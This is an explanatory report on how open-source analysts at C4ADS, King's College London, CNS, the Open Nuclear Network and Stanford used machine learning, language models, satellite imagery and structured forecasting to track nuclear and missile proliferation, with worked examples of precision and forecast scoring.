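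The labels came from US and Japanese government lists. Unlabeled cases could not be assumed innocent, since an unlisted importer might be a listed company under another spelling. The project therefore used positive-unlabeled learning, a family of methods for data in which only some of the positive cases are labeled. In a common version, the program treats a random sample of the unlabeled records as innocent, trains on them alongside the listed cases, and repeats this with many different samples. An unlabeled record that keeps scoring like the listed companies is worth checking.

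The model found 12,000 more shipments than the conventional screen and attributed up to twice as many to known companies. In one test on a weekly data delivery, it flagged 46 of 6,179 shipments. Analysts reviewed the 46 in about an hour, found several that manual screening had missed, and rejected two as false alarms. If the other 44 were correct, precision was about 96 percent. Recall is unknown because nobody reports checking the 6,133 shipments the model did not flag.

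The analysts then noticed that one ship had carried several of the flagged shipments, so they checked its other cargo. Some of that had gone to companies they considered likely to supply a weapons program. They distributed a finished report within two days of the shipments' arrival in port, early enough for an official to act on it. But the model was poor at finding companies that weren't already on a list.

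### Shipments that look unusual

To find new companies, the project used an autoencoder, a type of neural network that banks use to detect card fraud. An autoencoder compresses each record into a much smaller set of numbers, then tries to rebuild the original from them. It does this well only for patterns that were common in its training data. If most textile mills in the data import cotton and looms, the network will rebuild a record of a mill buying looms almost perfectly, but it will do badly on a record of a mill buying a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures how materials absorb light. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original record and the rebuilt one.

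Engineers trained the network on all shipments except those of companies with reported links to a country's weapons program. They then ran it on all the shipments, and analysts looked at unexplained ones for which the network's errors were about as large as for known high-risk shipments. The method produced 50 new leads from 4.3 million rows of trade data. The Commerce Department added at least four of the companies to the Entity List during the project.

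In one case, the network produced a lead that manual analysis had missed, a company with no recorded trade with any company already linked to a weapons program. The company was about half an hour from an enrichment facility and did not appear online or in corporate registries. It had imported lathes, heat exchangers, valves, ball bearings and spectrophotometers. The Commerce Department later acted against two of its foreign suppliers, but the descriptions in the trade records were too vague to establish whether any of the goods needed an export license.

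The method's design gives it three weaknesses. A company may look unusual because it is new, badly documented or in an odd line of business. The "normal" training data also included shipments by undiscovered front companies, so the network may have learned to treat some illicit trade as ordinary. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out to Physics Today that buyers who know about the method can try to make their trade look ordinary.

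### Ten companies and 200 hours

The pilot is best known for identifying at least ten companies that ended up on the Entity List and for methods that could save hundreds of analyst hours. Both results need some explanation.

The autoencoder identified only four of the ten companies. The other six came from the earlier mapping of Pakistani trade, which relied on network analysis and manual investigation. The listings are good outside evidence that C4ADS was looking at the right companies, because the Commerce Department has access to intelligence that C4ADS doesn't. They don't show that the department relied on C4ADS. Arterburn and colleagues claim only that public information can produce insights that "align with" law enforcement priorities.

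The claim about hours rests on a single figure, the 200 hours of data processing that the spelling model saved. Arterburn and colleagues don't explain how they measured it or over what period. The figure also covers preparing the data, not deciding whether a company is a front. In their summary, they say automated preparation could help identify twice as many high-risk "entities" as manual work, but their detailed results show a doubling of *shipments* attributed to companies already on a list, which is a much smaller achievement. The trade publication ExchangeMonitor put the claim about hours in the opening sentence of *Think Tanks Pushing Open Source Data and Machine Learning as Nonproliferation Aids* (2021).

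Lyman accepted that machine learning had proved useful in "certain limited cases" but doubted the study had shown that the benefits outweighed the costs. That was a fair judgment at the time, because Arterburn and colleagues had not yet tested the autoencoder on regularly updated data, and they thought some governments might respond by restricting access to trade records or publishing less detail.

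### When almost every firm is innocent

The work a search creates depends mostly on how many innocent firms it flags. Suppose a database covers 1,000,000 firms, of which 100 are buying for a weapons program. A classifier with 90 percent recall finds 90 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, it also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent firms. It flags 10,089 firms in all, so its precision, the share of flagged firms that are buying for a weapons program, is 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9 percent.

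If an analyst needs one working day to check each firm, the whole list will take 10,089 days. At 225 working days a year, that is almost 45 years, with all but 90 days spent on innocent firms. A team of ten would need four and a half years, and many of the front companies would have changed their names by then. The classifier is still far better than chance, since one in 112 of the firms it flags is a real case, compared with one in 10,000 firms picked at random. But the list needs further filtering before analysts can act on it.

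One way to reduce false alarms is to set a stricter threshold, but this misses more real cases. Another is to start with a smaller group in which real cases are more common, such as firms that share a supplier with a known buyer. The table below illustrates both with invented figures.

| Search | Firms flagged | Real cases found | Precision | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 firms; 90% recall, 1% false alarms | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% | 10 |
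| All 1,000,000 firms; 60% recall, 0.1% false alarms | 1,060 | 60 | 5.7% | 40 |
| Only 3,000 firms with a suspect supplier, 60 of them real; 90% recall, 1% false alarms | 83 | 54 | 65% | 46 |

Narrowing the search before running the classifier cuts one analyst's work from 45 years to 83 days. But the narrowed search misses the 40 real cases without a suspect supplier, however good the classifier is. The unregistered company near the enrichment facility was a case of this kind, which is a reason to run something like the autoencoder as well.

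The pilot's figures fit this pattern. The spelling model could reach about 96 percent precision because it searched for known companies, whose shipments made up roughly one in 140 of that week's records. The autoencoder's targets were much rarer, and at least four of its 50 leads, or 8 percent, later appeared on a government list. Its true precision may be higher, since a government doesn't list every company it suspects. The project kept the workload small enough for a few people by checking only the 50 most suspicious-looking records, so nobody knows how many real cases ranked lower.

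### Reading the world's press at King's College London

Written sources pose a similar problem of volume. Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London, began in 2011 with British government funding and at first collected and analyzed its material by hand. It later used trade data to look for front companies working for Pakistan's nuclear program, which led it to a suspected centrifuge plant under construction. *Automated Processing of Open Source Information for Nonproliferation Purposes* (Stewart, Lee and ElGebaly, 2018), published in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*, describes the test system the group built to automate the collection and first reading of such sources.

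Stewart, who headed Project Alpha, had trained as an engineer and worked in government. Ahmed ElGebaly had spent more than 18 years at the IAEA, where he helped track the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Alexander Lee was a research assistant who had worked on open-source investigations in Syria and Yemen. They combined existing commercial and open-source tools into one system.

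One news-monitoring system took articles from GDELT, a Google-supported project that collects news from around the world in 65 languages. Searches such as "Iran missile", "DPRK nuclear" and "uranium" returned about 5,000 new articles a day. To make this many articles readable, software has to store each one, translate it if necessary, pick out the names of people, companies and places, and add the result to a search index. Simple rules can then send articles to the right analyst, for example by country.

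A search of the index for "frequency changer", a device that can control the speed of centrifuges, also finds "frequency converter". A search by sound finds a name whether it is spelled Ahmed, Ahmad or Achmed. An analyst can also search for articles about places within five miles of the Iranian city of Isfahan, provided that the software has matched place names to the right coordinates.

Software can draw links between names in a database. King's kept records of companies in China with suspected North Korean connections, including their phone numbers, email addresses and locations. If two companies had the same phone number, the link chart connected them, which suggested that one might be a front for the other. A person could find such a match in a dozen records but would need software to find it in a hundred thousand.

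### Errors on one news story

The group tested four name-extraction tools on a 2001 news report about Iran's missile program, taken from a chronology compiled by CNS. Rosette did best, recognizing most of the missiles as products. Alchemy classified the Shehab-4 missile as a city and the number in a Russian missile's name as a distance. OpenCalais classified the Fajr rocket as a city, and GATE listed the newspaper *Al-Sharq Al-Awsat* as a person.

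The next test matched names to entries in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. This step matters because a link chart is useless if it merges two different people or weapons. Excluding generic terms such as "missile", Stewart and colleagues judged eight of 14 matches correct, five wrong and one probably wrong. The software correctly identified Tehran and the Iranian defense minister. It matched three missiles to the wrong entries: Toufan to a helicopter, Saeqeh to a fighter jet, and Tondar to a group of Iranian exiles in Los Angeles. It also matched the reporter Steve Rodan to a Scottish-born chemist and politician with the same name.

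The software got only two of the six weapons in the list right. General-purpose tools did worst on the specialist names that a weapons analyst cares about, presumably because those names are rare in the text the tools learn from. One news story is too small a sample to establish an error rate, and Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that they had no sound statistical tests and judged the tools mainly by impression.

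Other parts of the system had faults that affect its value as evidence. Google's translations were better than Microsoft's, but both were poor by human standards. The same passage could come out differently when the group translated it later, because the companies kept updating their software, so an analyst who quotes a machine translation may be unable to reproduce it a year later. Google's image-recognition service correctly tagged a picture of a pressure gauge of the kind that export controls may cover, but it labelled a group member's photograph of a stapler as most likely a computer mouse.

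The group had not yet managed to automate deciding whether an article was relevant. That would have required a large set of hand-sorted articles for each language, so a person still had to judge whatever the search rules let through. Stewart and colleagues concluded that such systems could help human analysts but could not replace them.

### Large language models at CNS

By June 2023, Stewart was running CNS's Washington office and could try large language models (LLMs), a new type of tool. LLMs are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can write, summarize and answer questions. Users can describe a category to an LLM in plain words instead of labeling thousands of examples, which removes one of the obstacles the King's group had faced. Stewart could ask a model whether a paper dealt with missile guidance and get a usable answer without training anything.

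At a CNS seminar, Stewart (2023, *Large Language Models*) described several such uses. He had used an LLM to turn 10,000 tenders (notices inviting bids for goods and services) into a single structured dataset. Tenders come in many formats, and he thought other machine-learning methods couldn't do this without human review. He had also taken 2,000 academic papers that mentioned machine learning and weapons and used an LLM to sort them by military system.

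A third project was an online archive of 10,000 original nonproliferation documents. Most had no catalog information, so LLMs produced it and wrote summaries. The models could process text from poor scans, even with many wrong letters. For videos, the speech-recognition program Whisper made transcripts that an LLM could then summarize.

In one failed experiment, Stewart tried to have an LLM run a simulation exercise, in which the organizer releases new developments in stages and participants respond. The model just repeated the scenario. He also warned that LLMs cost more to run than simpler programs and sometimes give wrong answers. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the failed exercise no longer shows what they can do, but they can still make occasional errors in a large dataset.

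Stewart gave no error rate for the tenders or the papers, but an analyst could estimate one from a sample. If the analyst compared 300 randomly chosen tenders with the originals and found no mistakes, the true error rate would very probably be below 1 percent (3 ÷ 300, by a standard statistical rule of thumb). Up to 100 of the 10,000 entries could still be wrong. That hardly matters for a study of general trends, but a false entry that ties a real company to a weapons program could do serious harm. The published account of the talk is itself an example of the method, since ChatGPT wrote it from Stewart's slides and a person lightly edited it.

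Other people at CNS worked on related tools. CNS (2023) listed Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, its scientist in residence, as studying whether simulations of many interacting software agents could help with arms control negotiations and verification. Arterburn and colleagues cite a 2020 CNS paper by Jamie Withorne on machine learning for trade controls. But Stewart, rather than the imagery team in Monterey, had brought CNS its experience of building text-processing systems when he came from London.

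### From research tool to research agenda

CNS presented a research and training agenda on AI at a seminar on January 24, 2024. According to CNS (2024), one of its five parts was using AI for nonproliferation work, including export controls, image recognition and the analysis of open sources. Another was testing whether AI models could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The agenda also covered the security risks of AI, advice to governments and international organizations, and education.

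At the event, Natasha Bajema, a senior research associate who had studied how new technologies affect nuclear decision-making, introduced the priorities. Stewart spoke twice, first to demonstrate AI tools for research and then to discuss policy and governance. Steven De La Fuente, who had processed the Yongbyon images, talked about using AI to collect open-source data and analyze imagery. Sarah Shoker of OpenAI described the company's efforts to find out whether its most advanced models could help people seeking weapons of mass destruction (WMD).

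Stewart (2024) wrote in *A Research and Training Agenda on Artificial Intelligence for WMD Nonproliferation*, a short note about the seminar, that he had been developing machine-learning approaches to nonproliferation for at least a decade. He thought hype made it necessary to identify specific uses and misuses of the technology. He also believed that LLMs could contribute to the spread of weapons and that regulation was falling short, a concern he developed in a later framework for assessing those risks.

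Stewart links technical work to AI governance because he had built text-processing systems before he worked on AI policy, and had used LLMs enough to know some of their faults firsthand. CNS made the same connection when it promised governance advice "informed by its hands-on knowledge of AI" and its familiarity with international institutions. It was partly seeking support, since it added that the agenda would need more funding and new partners.

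The link has limits, however, because judging whether a chatbot's advice on uranium enrichment is correct takes weapons knowledge, which extracting data from tenders doesn't teach. Much of the governance work also drew on other experience. In 2023 Stewart compared proposals for regulating AI with the history of nonproliferation agreements and concluded that the IAEA was not the best model, a conclusion that required knowing how the IAEA works. Allison Berke, who directed the center's chemical and biological weapons program, presented research on AI tools that could help design new toxins.

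The training part of the agenda led to *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema, 2024), a guide that explains to diplomats and policymakers how LLMs work, where they go wrong and how to write instructions for them. It describes ways to adapt a model to a specialist subject, including retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and gives them to the model with the question. With an archive like Stewart's, this would let a user check an answer against the original documents. The guide also covers red teaming and American and European regulation, so officials reading it to learn about a research tool would also encounter the main questions of AI governance.

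CNS's *Nonproliferation Review*, the field's main journal, has since published Yanliang Pan's article "Next-Generation OSINT: Machine Learning for Tracking Nuclear and Missile Proliferation". CNS's *AI* page says it examines how AI is changing open-source monitoring. Pan and Daihan Cheng had already argued in the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control Today* (2025) that LLMs could help reduce WMD risks.

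Unlike Stewart, Pan started with regional and policy expertise. According to CNS, Pan has degrees in Eurasian, Russian and East European studies and in nonproliferation, has studied the Russian and Chinese nuclear industries, and coordinates the center's contacts with Chinese experts. Pan's known research on AI governance also predates the known writing on machine-learning methods. Pan was already researching China's approach to AI governance in 2023, two years before the article with Cheng, and later spoke at the center's Asilomar conference on AI.

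## The Open Nuclear Network in Vienna

Melissa Hanham, who had led Geo4Nonpro at CNS, went on to build a larger operation in Vienna as deputy director of the Open Nuclear Network (ONN). ONN aimed to keep crises between nuclear-armed states from escalating, beyond the study of weapons programs that CNS did.

Open Nuclear Network's *Mission* attributes runaway escalation partly to a lack of information that both sides can trust. In a crisis, the only timely evidence may come from one side's intelligence agencies. The other side has good reason to doubt that evidence, and leaders have less and less time to check it. ONN therefore recruited civilian analysts from several countries, whose findings could reach officials directly or through its network of former officials. Vienna suited this plan because the IAEA, the organization preparing to verify the nuclear test ban, and many arms control diplomats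 work there.

Marcel Arsenault and Cynda Collins Arsenault, Canadian philanthropists who founded both One Earth Future and PAX sapiens, funded Open Nuclear Network (ONN). In June 2024 they moved ONN from One Earth Future to PAX sapiens. ONN explained that One Earth Future would concentrate on peacebuilding in fragile countries and PAX sapiens on catastrophic risks. PAX sapiens works on three: pandemics, armed conflict between the United States and China, and the use of nuclear weapons. AI is not among them, so ONN's funder gave it no obvious encouragement to work on AI governance.

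### Datayo

Hanham also directed Datayo, ONN's online platform for sharing and analyzing data. In *Saving the World with Datayo* (2020), an episode of the Arms Control Wonk podcast, which Jeffrey Lewis co-hosts, she compared it to Google Docs. Users could work together on satellite images, photographs, videos and official statements. The collection included more than 40,000 North Korean videos, and software could transcribe any of them in Korean. Hanham planned to use other programs to sort the transcripts by topic or estimate their tone. She also expected that within days users would be able to circle a truck in a video and have the circle follow it across the screen.

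Datayo kept a record of the data, algorithms and people behind every chart. Hanham wanted this because she hoped to persuade North Korean officials, who she assumed would have their own intelligence analysts look for flaws in any ONN report. A colleague had walked to the North Korean embassy in Vienna to deliver an invitation to join ONN's network of former officials. The network had members from the other five countries in the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear program, but North Korea had not accepted.

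ONN had only six analysts, and Hanham hoped a crowd would give it the equivalent of hundreds or thousands. At the time of the podcast, Datayo had about 300 users and had temporarily stopped accepting more. Satellite images were expensive, and licenses and US export controls meant that everyone had to give a real name, occupation and country. Hanham had to turn away some skilled analysts because they worked for governments or international organizations that didn't let them give these details.

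ONN's current platform is more conventional. Open Nuclear Network's *About Data Centre* describes a regular news digest, a collection of analyses and a database of sanctions on North Korea. It doesn't mention Datayo or any shared workspace where outsiders can annotate images. ONN appears to have given up that part of the plan, and the costs and restrictions Hanham described may be part of the reason.

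### Regional experts with technical tools

The analysts Hanham introduced on the podcast were mostly specialists in countries or weapons. Katsuhisa Furukawa had investigated sanctions violations for a UN panel of experts. Xu Tianran, a missile specialist, was a former journalist who had taught himself open-source analysis. Another analyst had degrees from the Middlebury Institute and MGIMO, a Moscow university that trains diplomats.

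Jaewoo Shin had the most explicit data role. Open Nuclear Network's *Meet Nuclear Analyst Jaewoo Shin* quotes him as using "open source data, statistics and machine learning" to study nuclear risks, at first on the Korean Peninsula. His degrees were in political science and international relations, and he discovered open-source research during an internship in which he had to study North Korea's fishing industry. At ONN he worked on analyzing Korean text. According to Hanham, North and South Korean usage differ but the available language software treated them alike, so the team had to gradually teach it the differences.

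This was more hands-on work with language software than the CNS imagery team did. But the studies ONN has since published under Shin's name mainly concern test sites, uranium enrichment and reactors, and rely on satellite images and physics. Machine learning was part of his job, but there is little published evidence of its results.

### Whether to publish a true finding

Because ONN aimed to calm crises, publishing was harder for it than for a center concerned only with accuracy. In *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence*, written with Shin, Hanham recalls analyzing photographs that North Korea released in 2017 of a silver device it presented as a nuclear warhead. She estimated the device's size from Kim Jong Un's height and a missile in the background, then studied the wires and panels on its surface. She decided not to publish the measurements because they might help someone design a weapon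 or make North Korean propaganda more believable.

ONN and the Stanley Center, an American peace and security foundation, brought analysts, journalists and satellite companies together in Colorado to discuss such cases. Participants felt pressure to be accurate, fast and newsworthy at once, and had almost no guidance to consult. ONN then wrote its own code of ethics, which puts the global good, transparency, accuracy and independence first. ONN also began setting up internal peer review, outside challenges to its analyses before publication, and a procedure for correcting errors publicly.

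The staff practiced for these decisions. When rumors spread in 2020 that Kim was dead or in a coma, they gave themselves 24 hours to write the best brief they could, then reviewed its faults. Hanham told the podcast that ONN sometimes had to choose between publishing a finding and sending it only to its network of former officials. Sending it privately might avoid inflaming a crisis, but it also keeps other analysts from checking the work.

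### Reading the Punggye-ri test site

North Korea last tested a nuclear weapon in 2017, at Punggye-ri, and blew up the site's tunnels the next year. In March 2022, ONN reported new construction, more traffic and digging at one of the four old tunnels. UPI (2022) presented this as a sign that the country was preparing for another test. North Korea restored the tunnel but did not conduct a test. ONN used the site as a case study for comparing types of images and ways of processing them. It then examined Punggye-ri and three other test sites, in Russia, China and the United States, from July 2023 to March 2024.

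*Harnessing Satellite Imagery Analysis for CTBT Verification* (Shin, Degtyarev and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts monitor test sites with optical, infrared and radar images. Before a test, they look for signs of preparation such as drilling towers, cables, new roads and heaps of mining debris. Afterwards, they look for sunken ground, which radar revealed at Punggye-ri in 2017.

Analysts can combine radar images from several dates into one picture, for example by showing the first date in red, the second in green and the third in blue. Ground that reflected the radar equally each time looks gray, while anything that changed appears in color. For Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, ONN made a composite from 14 radar images taken between December 2023 and March 2024 and laid it over a terrain model. Radar was a good choice because the site gets little or no daylight for part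 of that period.

Shin and colleagues include an Airbus image of Punggye-ri, taken on January 1, 2024, that shows a restored tunnel entrance and signs of people nearby. Throughout the period, Open Nuclear Network saw only maintenance and a few vehicles and people around the administrative buildings and the restored tunnel. It concluded that the site was "likely in a standby mode" until the leadership decided to restore it further or prepare a test.

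That is only partly reassuring, because ONN thought North Korea might be able to test quickly without major additional work, and satellites might then give little warning. The 2022 report had the opposite problem, since the visible work made a test possible but didn't show that anyone had decided to hold one.

Small experiments are even harder to rule out. A subcritical experiment uses nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and in satellite images it can look the same as a test of conventional explosives. Planet's satellite images of the US site in Nevada show that equipment moved after a chemical explosion in a tunnel in October 2023, but analysts could interpret the change because they knew about the explosion. ONN therefore argues that satellites should supplement other monitoring and that governments should say more about what they do at their test sites.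 Shin and colleagues add that there are few older images for comparison and that new testing equipment could change the signs analysts look for.

### Seven years on North Korea's program

A longer study tried to work out what North Korea could do with its nuclear material. VERTIC led the project with CNS and the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, and the Canadian government paid for it. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Completes Multi-year VERTIC-led Project on Open-Source Assessments* (2026), the project ran from 2019 until a launch event in Vienna on March 26, 2026.

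In the first phase, VERTIC and CNS modeled every stage from uranium mining to weapons-grade material. ONN used the resulting estimates to ask what kinds of arsenal North Korea could build, since material used in one type of warhead is not available for another. In the second phase, the partners extended the estimates to 2034. ONN and VERTIC also worked with Uppsala University in Sweden on a new reactor at Yongbyon. They modeled its core to estimate how much plutonium it could make depending on how it was run, and identified signs in satellite images that could help show how it was being run.

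Looking ten years ahead required judgments that went beyond images and physics. In February 2024, ONN, VERTIC and CNS held a two-day workshop with the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, where specialists made structured predictions about the program. By then ONN was making forecasting a regular part of its work.

### How structured forecasting works

ONN judged that Punggye-ri was "likely" on standby, which leaves readers to guess the probability. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military chiefs put the chance of success at 30 percent but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly understood as favorable odds.

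A forecaster's probability helps only if the question has a clear answer. People could argue indefinitely over "Is North Korea getting ready to test?" Open Nuclear Network's *Project Loop*, which describes the network's current forecasting program, offers a better form, the probability that a named country will conduct a nuclear weapon test in the next six months. The question still needs an exact closing date, a rule on whether subcritical experiments count, and a source for settling the answer.

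Participants then give probabilities and reasons, and the organizers combine the numbers. If three people answer 10, 20 and 60 percent, the mean is 30 percent and the median, the middle answer, is 20 percent. Williams and colleagues used medians because one extreme answer hardly affects them.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no test, the three people score 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, an average of about 0.14, while their mean forecast of 30 percent scores 0.09. ONN claims that a combined forecast is "always more accurate than any single person's view", but here two of the three people beat it. The mean forecast is only guaranteed to score no worse than the average of the individual scores. That is still a good reason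 to combine forecasts, because nobody knows beforehand who will do best.

Each month, Project Loop's participants, who include ONN's staff and a roster of outside experts, collect signs of trouble, forecast what may follow and take the results to policymakers. Like Datayo as originally conceived, the project relies partly on outsiders, but they now contribute information and probabilities instead of annotating images and videos.

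### The 2024 expert study

ONN's largest forecasting project was its 2024 study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction. The institute led and published the study, and six of the nine authors belonged to it. The other three were ONN's director, Andreas Persbo, and two of its staff members, Kseniia Pirnavskaia and Karim Kamel. ONN analysts also helped choose the policies that participants assessed. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, paid for the research.

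The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The researchers emailed 514 nuclear specialists and also advertised through professional groups. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 had enough experience and 110 completed the first survey. The study also included 41 "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in earlier prediction contests, and gave members of the public a shorter survey. The median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the two main surveys.

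| Group | People | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

If the risk were the same every year, the experts' 5 percent would mean about 0.24 percent a year and the superforecasters' 1 percent about 0.05 percent. Such small annual risks add up. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares them to a 1 percent chance of a long delay on each flight, which becomes about a 63 percent chance of at least one long delay over 100 flights.

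It is hard to say which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that closed within months, which doesn't show that they can judge risks 20 years away. Nuclear experts have some history of high estimates. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 specialists was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred. An event with a 20 percent chance usually doesn't happen, so this doesn't prove them wrong. The Carnegie Endowment, which ran its own pilot study of nuclear forecasting in 2025, treats disagreement between experts and skilled forecasters as some indication of how uncertain the forecasts are. By that measure, the fivefold gap between the medians is a reason not to rely on either number.

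The main forecasts can't be scored until 2045, so the researchers added some questions that would close in 2026 and also used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict the median expert's answer. Earlier research had found that this method can produce forecasts as accurate as those people make when they are rewarded based on the real outcome. But it rewards people for knowing what experts think, so it can't reveal a mistake that most experts share.

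Participants also estimated how particular events would change the risk. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030 and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of catastrophe by about 2.3. Someone who puts the overall risk at 5 percent would then put it at 11.5 percent if China invades and, to be consistent, at about 2.8 percent if it doesn't, because 0.25 × 11.5 + 0.75 × 2.8 is roughly 5. Williams and colleagues discarded forecasts that failed this kind of consistency check. These made up less than 5 percent of all forecasts, although 50 of the 151 experts and superforecasters gave at least one.

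The most popular policy was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 percent, and that six general policies together would halve the risk.

### What ONN has done on AI

One of those six policies concerned AI. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States would agree on how to assess the risks of AI models in nuclear command and communications systems, and would suspend the use of high-risk ones. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster by 7 percent. Experts gave it a 20 percent chance of adoption, the highest of the six. The agreement would be a narrow form of AI governance, since it would restrict how governments use AI in one kind of system but put no duties on the companies that develop it. The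 study measured support for the idea but did not work out how to assess a model or verify the suspension.

In May 2025, Kamel and Pirnavskaia led a workshop on AI and nuclear risk at EAGxPrague, an effective altruism conference. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN leads forecasting workshop on AI and nuclear nexus at EAGxPrague* (2025), about 50 people from technology, policy and academia did forecasting exercises on how AI might change nuclear policy and strategy, and discussed whether AI could improve early warning and decision-making. ONN's account gives no forecasts or recommendations, so the workshop is better evidence of interest in the subject than of research.

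ONN has also published outside commentary, including *AI and Nuclear Strategy Under Trump 2.0* (Saltini, 2025) by Alice Saltini, a nonresident expert at CNS. She accepts that AI could help detect threats and process sensor data, but warns that errors could spread unnoticed through complex systems or that decisions could outpace human oversight. She recommends estimating how likely particular AI failures are to cause escalation. She suggests that the US government could use the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on generative AI as a model, which would apply a method from AI governance to nuclear policy.

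Open Nuclear Network's *Publications and Analyses* lists reports from 2026 on North Korean missiles, NATO's eastern flank, the Iran war and possible nuclear escalation between the United States and China, but none with a title or summary about AI governance. In October 2026, an ONN staff member spoke at a UN Disarmament Week event on disarmament in the digital age.

The forecasting staff did most of ONN's own work on AI. Kamel and Pirnavskaia worked on both the expert study and the Prague workshop, while Shin and the other imagery analysts are not listed as authors or facilitators of either. ONN's AI work is therefore connected to its earlier work through forecasting and nuclear policy, and there is no sign that image analysis or machine learning led to it.

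## Image recognition at Stanford, Sandia and Princeton

CNS's imagery team used models that companies had trained, as in its road-data search, and ONN published little machine-learning work of any kind. Projects at Stanford University, Sandia National Laboratories and Princeton University show more clearly what engineers, images and labels such work requires, and so how much a small policy center could do alone.

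### A uranium mine at Pyongsan

North Korea's only confirmed uranium mill is at Pyongsan, beside a mine. International inspectors last went there in 1992. In *Assessing Uranium Ore Processing Activities Using Satellite Imagery at Pyongsan* (2021), Park, McNulty and colleagues tried to estimate how much ore the mill could process. Sulgiye Park was then a fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Her co-authors included Allison Puccioni, the imagery analyst who has written about her field's lack of professional standards.

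Orbital Insight, a company that analyzes satellite images, let the group use its platform in exchange for feedback. One of its programs divides the ground into types such as forest, grassland, roads and buildings, and puts whatever it can't identify under "others". The researchers ran it on images with 1.5-meter pixels, taken from March to May of each year from 2017 to 2020. Over that period, the area of vegetation fell by 20 percent and "others" grew almost fourfold.

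The program had no category for mine waste. Ordinary satellite pictures showed heaps of dark crushed rock spreading at the mine, so Park and colleagues concluded that the growth in the "others" category was probably the mine and its waste. They warned that a loss of vegetation doesn't always mean a mine has grown. The season could also affect the result, since Korean hillsides turn green between March and May. The study gives no error rate for the program at this site.

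The fourfold figure is hard to interpret. North Korea has mined Pyongsan since at least the early 1990s, and three more years at a steady rate would have added only about a tenth to the waste. Either mining sped up sharply, or the program also counted other bare ground as waste. Defense One adopted the first explanation in its headline, *North Korean Uranium Mining Picked Up From 2017 to 2020*, but Park and colleagues claim only that production continued.

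Other analysts had reached the same conclusion by eye. 38 North's *North Korea’s Uranium Mining and Milling Operations Continue at Pyongsan* (2018) reported that the waste heaps and the mill's waste pond had grown significantly since 2016. *Recent Activity at the Pyongsan Uranium Concentrate Plant*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described further growth after June 2020. Both reports support the finding of growth but don't confirm how much there was.

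Most of the Stanford study didn't use machine learning. Park and colleagues measured the mill's tanks and buildings in satellite images and compared them with standard equipment. They estimated that the mill could process 750 to 1,200 tonnes of ore a day, or at most 360,000 tonnes a year. But the waste pond seemed to hold less than 300,000 tonnes, which implied an average of only about 16,500 tonnes a year. They called the pond's volume speculative because the images couldn't show its depth. Even so, the gap is large enough that milling capacity is unlikely to limit North Korea's weapons program. This finding, which came from knowledge of how uranium mills work, is more useful than the change in land use.

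The software's main benefit was speed. Park told Defense One that it cut a task that took tens of hours to less than one hour, and that she planned to use similar software to count railcars. Later reports describe continued activity at the site. 38 North's *Pyongsan Uranium Mines* (2023) found continued work at the main mine and new activity at three mines that had seemed dormant since 2003. According to Daily NK (2026), images from April 2026 show the plant still running, with new construction and expanding waste deposits.

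### Vehicles and heat

Stanford students worked with companies in much the same way. Stanford FSI's *A class project shines new light on an Iranian nuclear facility* describes how Arelena Shala and Katharine Leede studied construction near Iran's Natanz enrichment complex in 2021. Puccioni put them in touch with the satellite company BlackSky, which provided images. Orbital Insight's staff helped them use a program to count vehicles in 84 images taken over three years. The students dated the start of construction to a two-week period in 2020 and found nine times as many vehicles at the site over the next three months. The counts show how fast the work was growing, but it took other evidence to conclude that Iran was building an underground centrifuge assembly plant.

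Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) then supported a teaching experiment with thermal images. In the summer of 2023, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-1, the first commercial satellite to take high-resolution thermal images. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) announced a talk on the results by Park, Puccioni and Francesca Verville, a master's student. Imagery analysts and students had compared the thermal images with ordinary ones and other open sources, partly to find out how AI could help. They concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably running.

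People judged whether a site was making nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI said that no automatic method could do this, because the signs are subtle, differ between sites and are often hidden on purpose. Such a method would be useful because there are more images than analysts can review. Commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometers a day, while an analyst can review about 100, so reviewing one million square kilometers a day would take 10,000 analysts.

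Heat seemed a promising sign to detect automatically. SatVu's *Use case*, the company's account of its work on North Korea's Yongbyon complex, reports heat from two reactors and warm water from a pumping station in late 2023. CSIS studied two years of lower-resolution Landsat heat images and found strong patterns that matched known operating periods, but stressed the method's limits.

According to Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*, North Korea renovated the older reactor's building in the summer of 2025, and its outer surface has shown no heat since, probably because of insulating cladding. Warm water still flows into the river, so the reactor appears to be running. A classifier trained in 2023 to identify running reactors by their hot roofs would now classify this one as idle.

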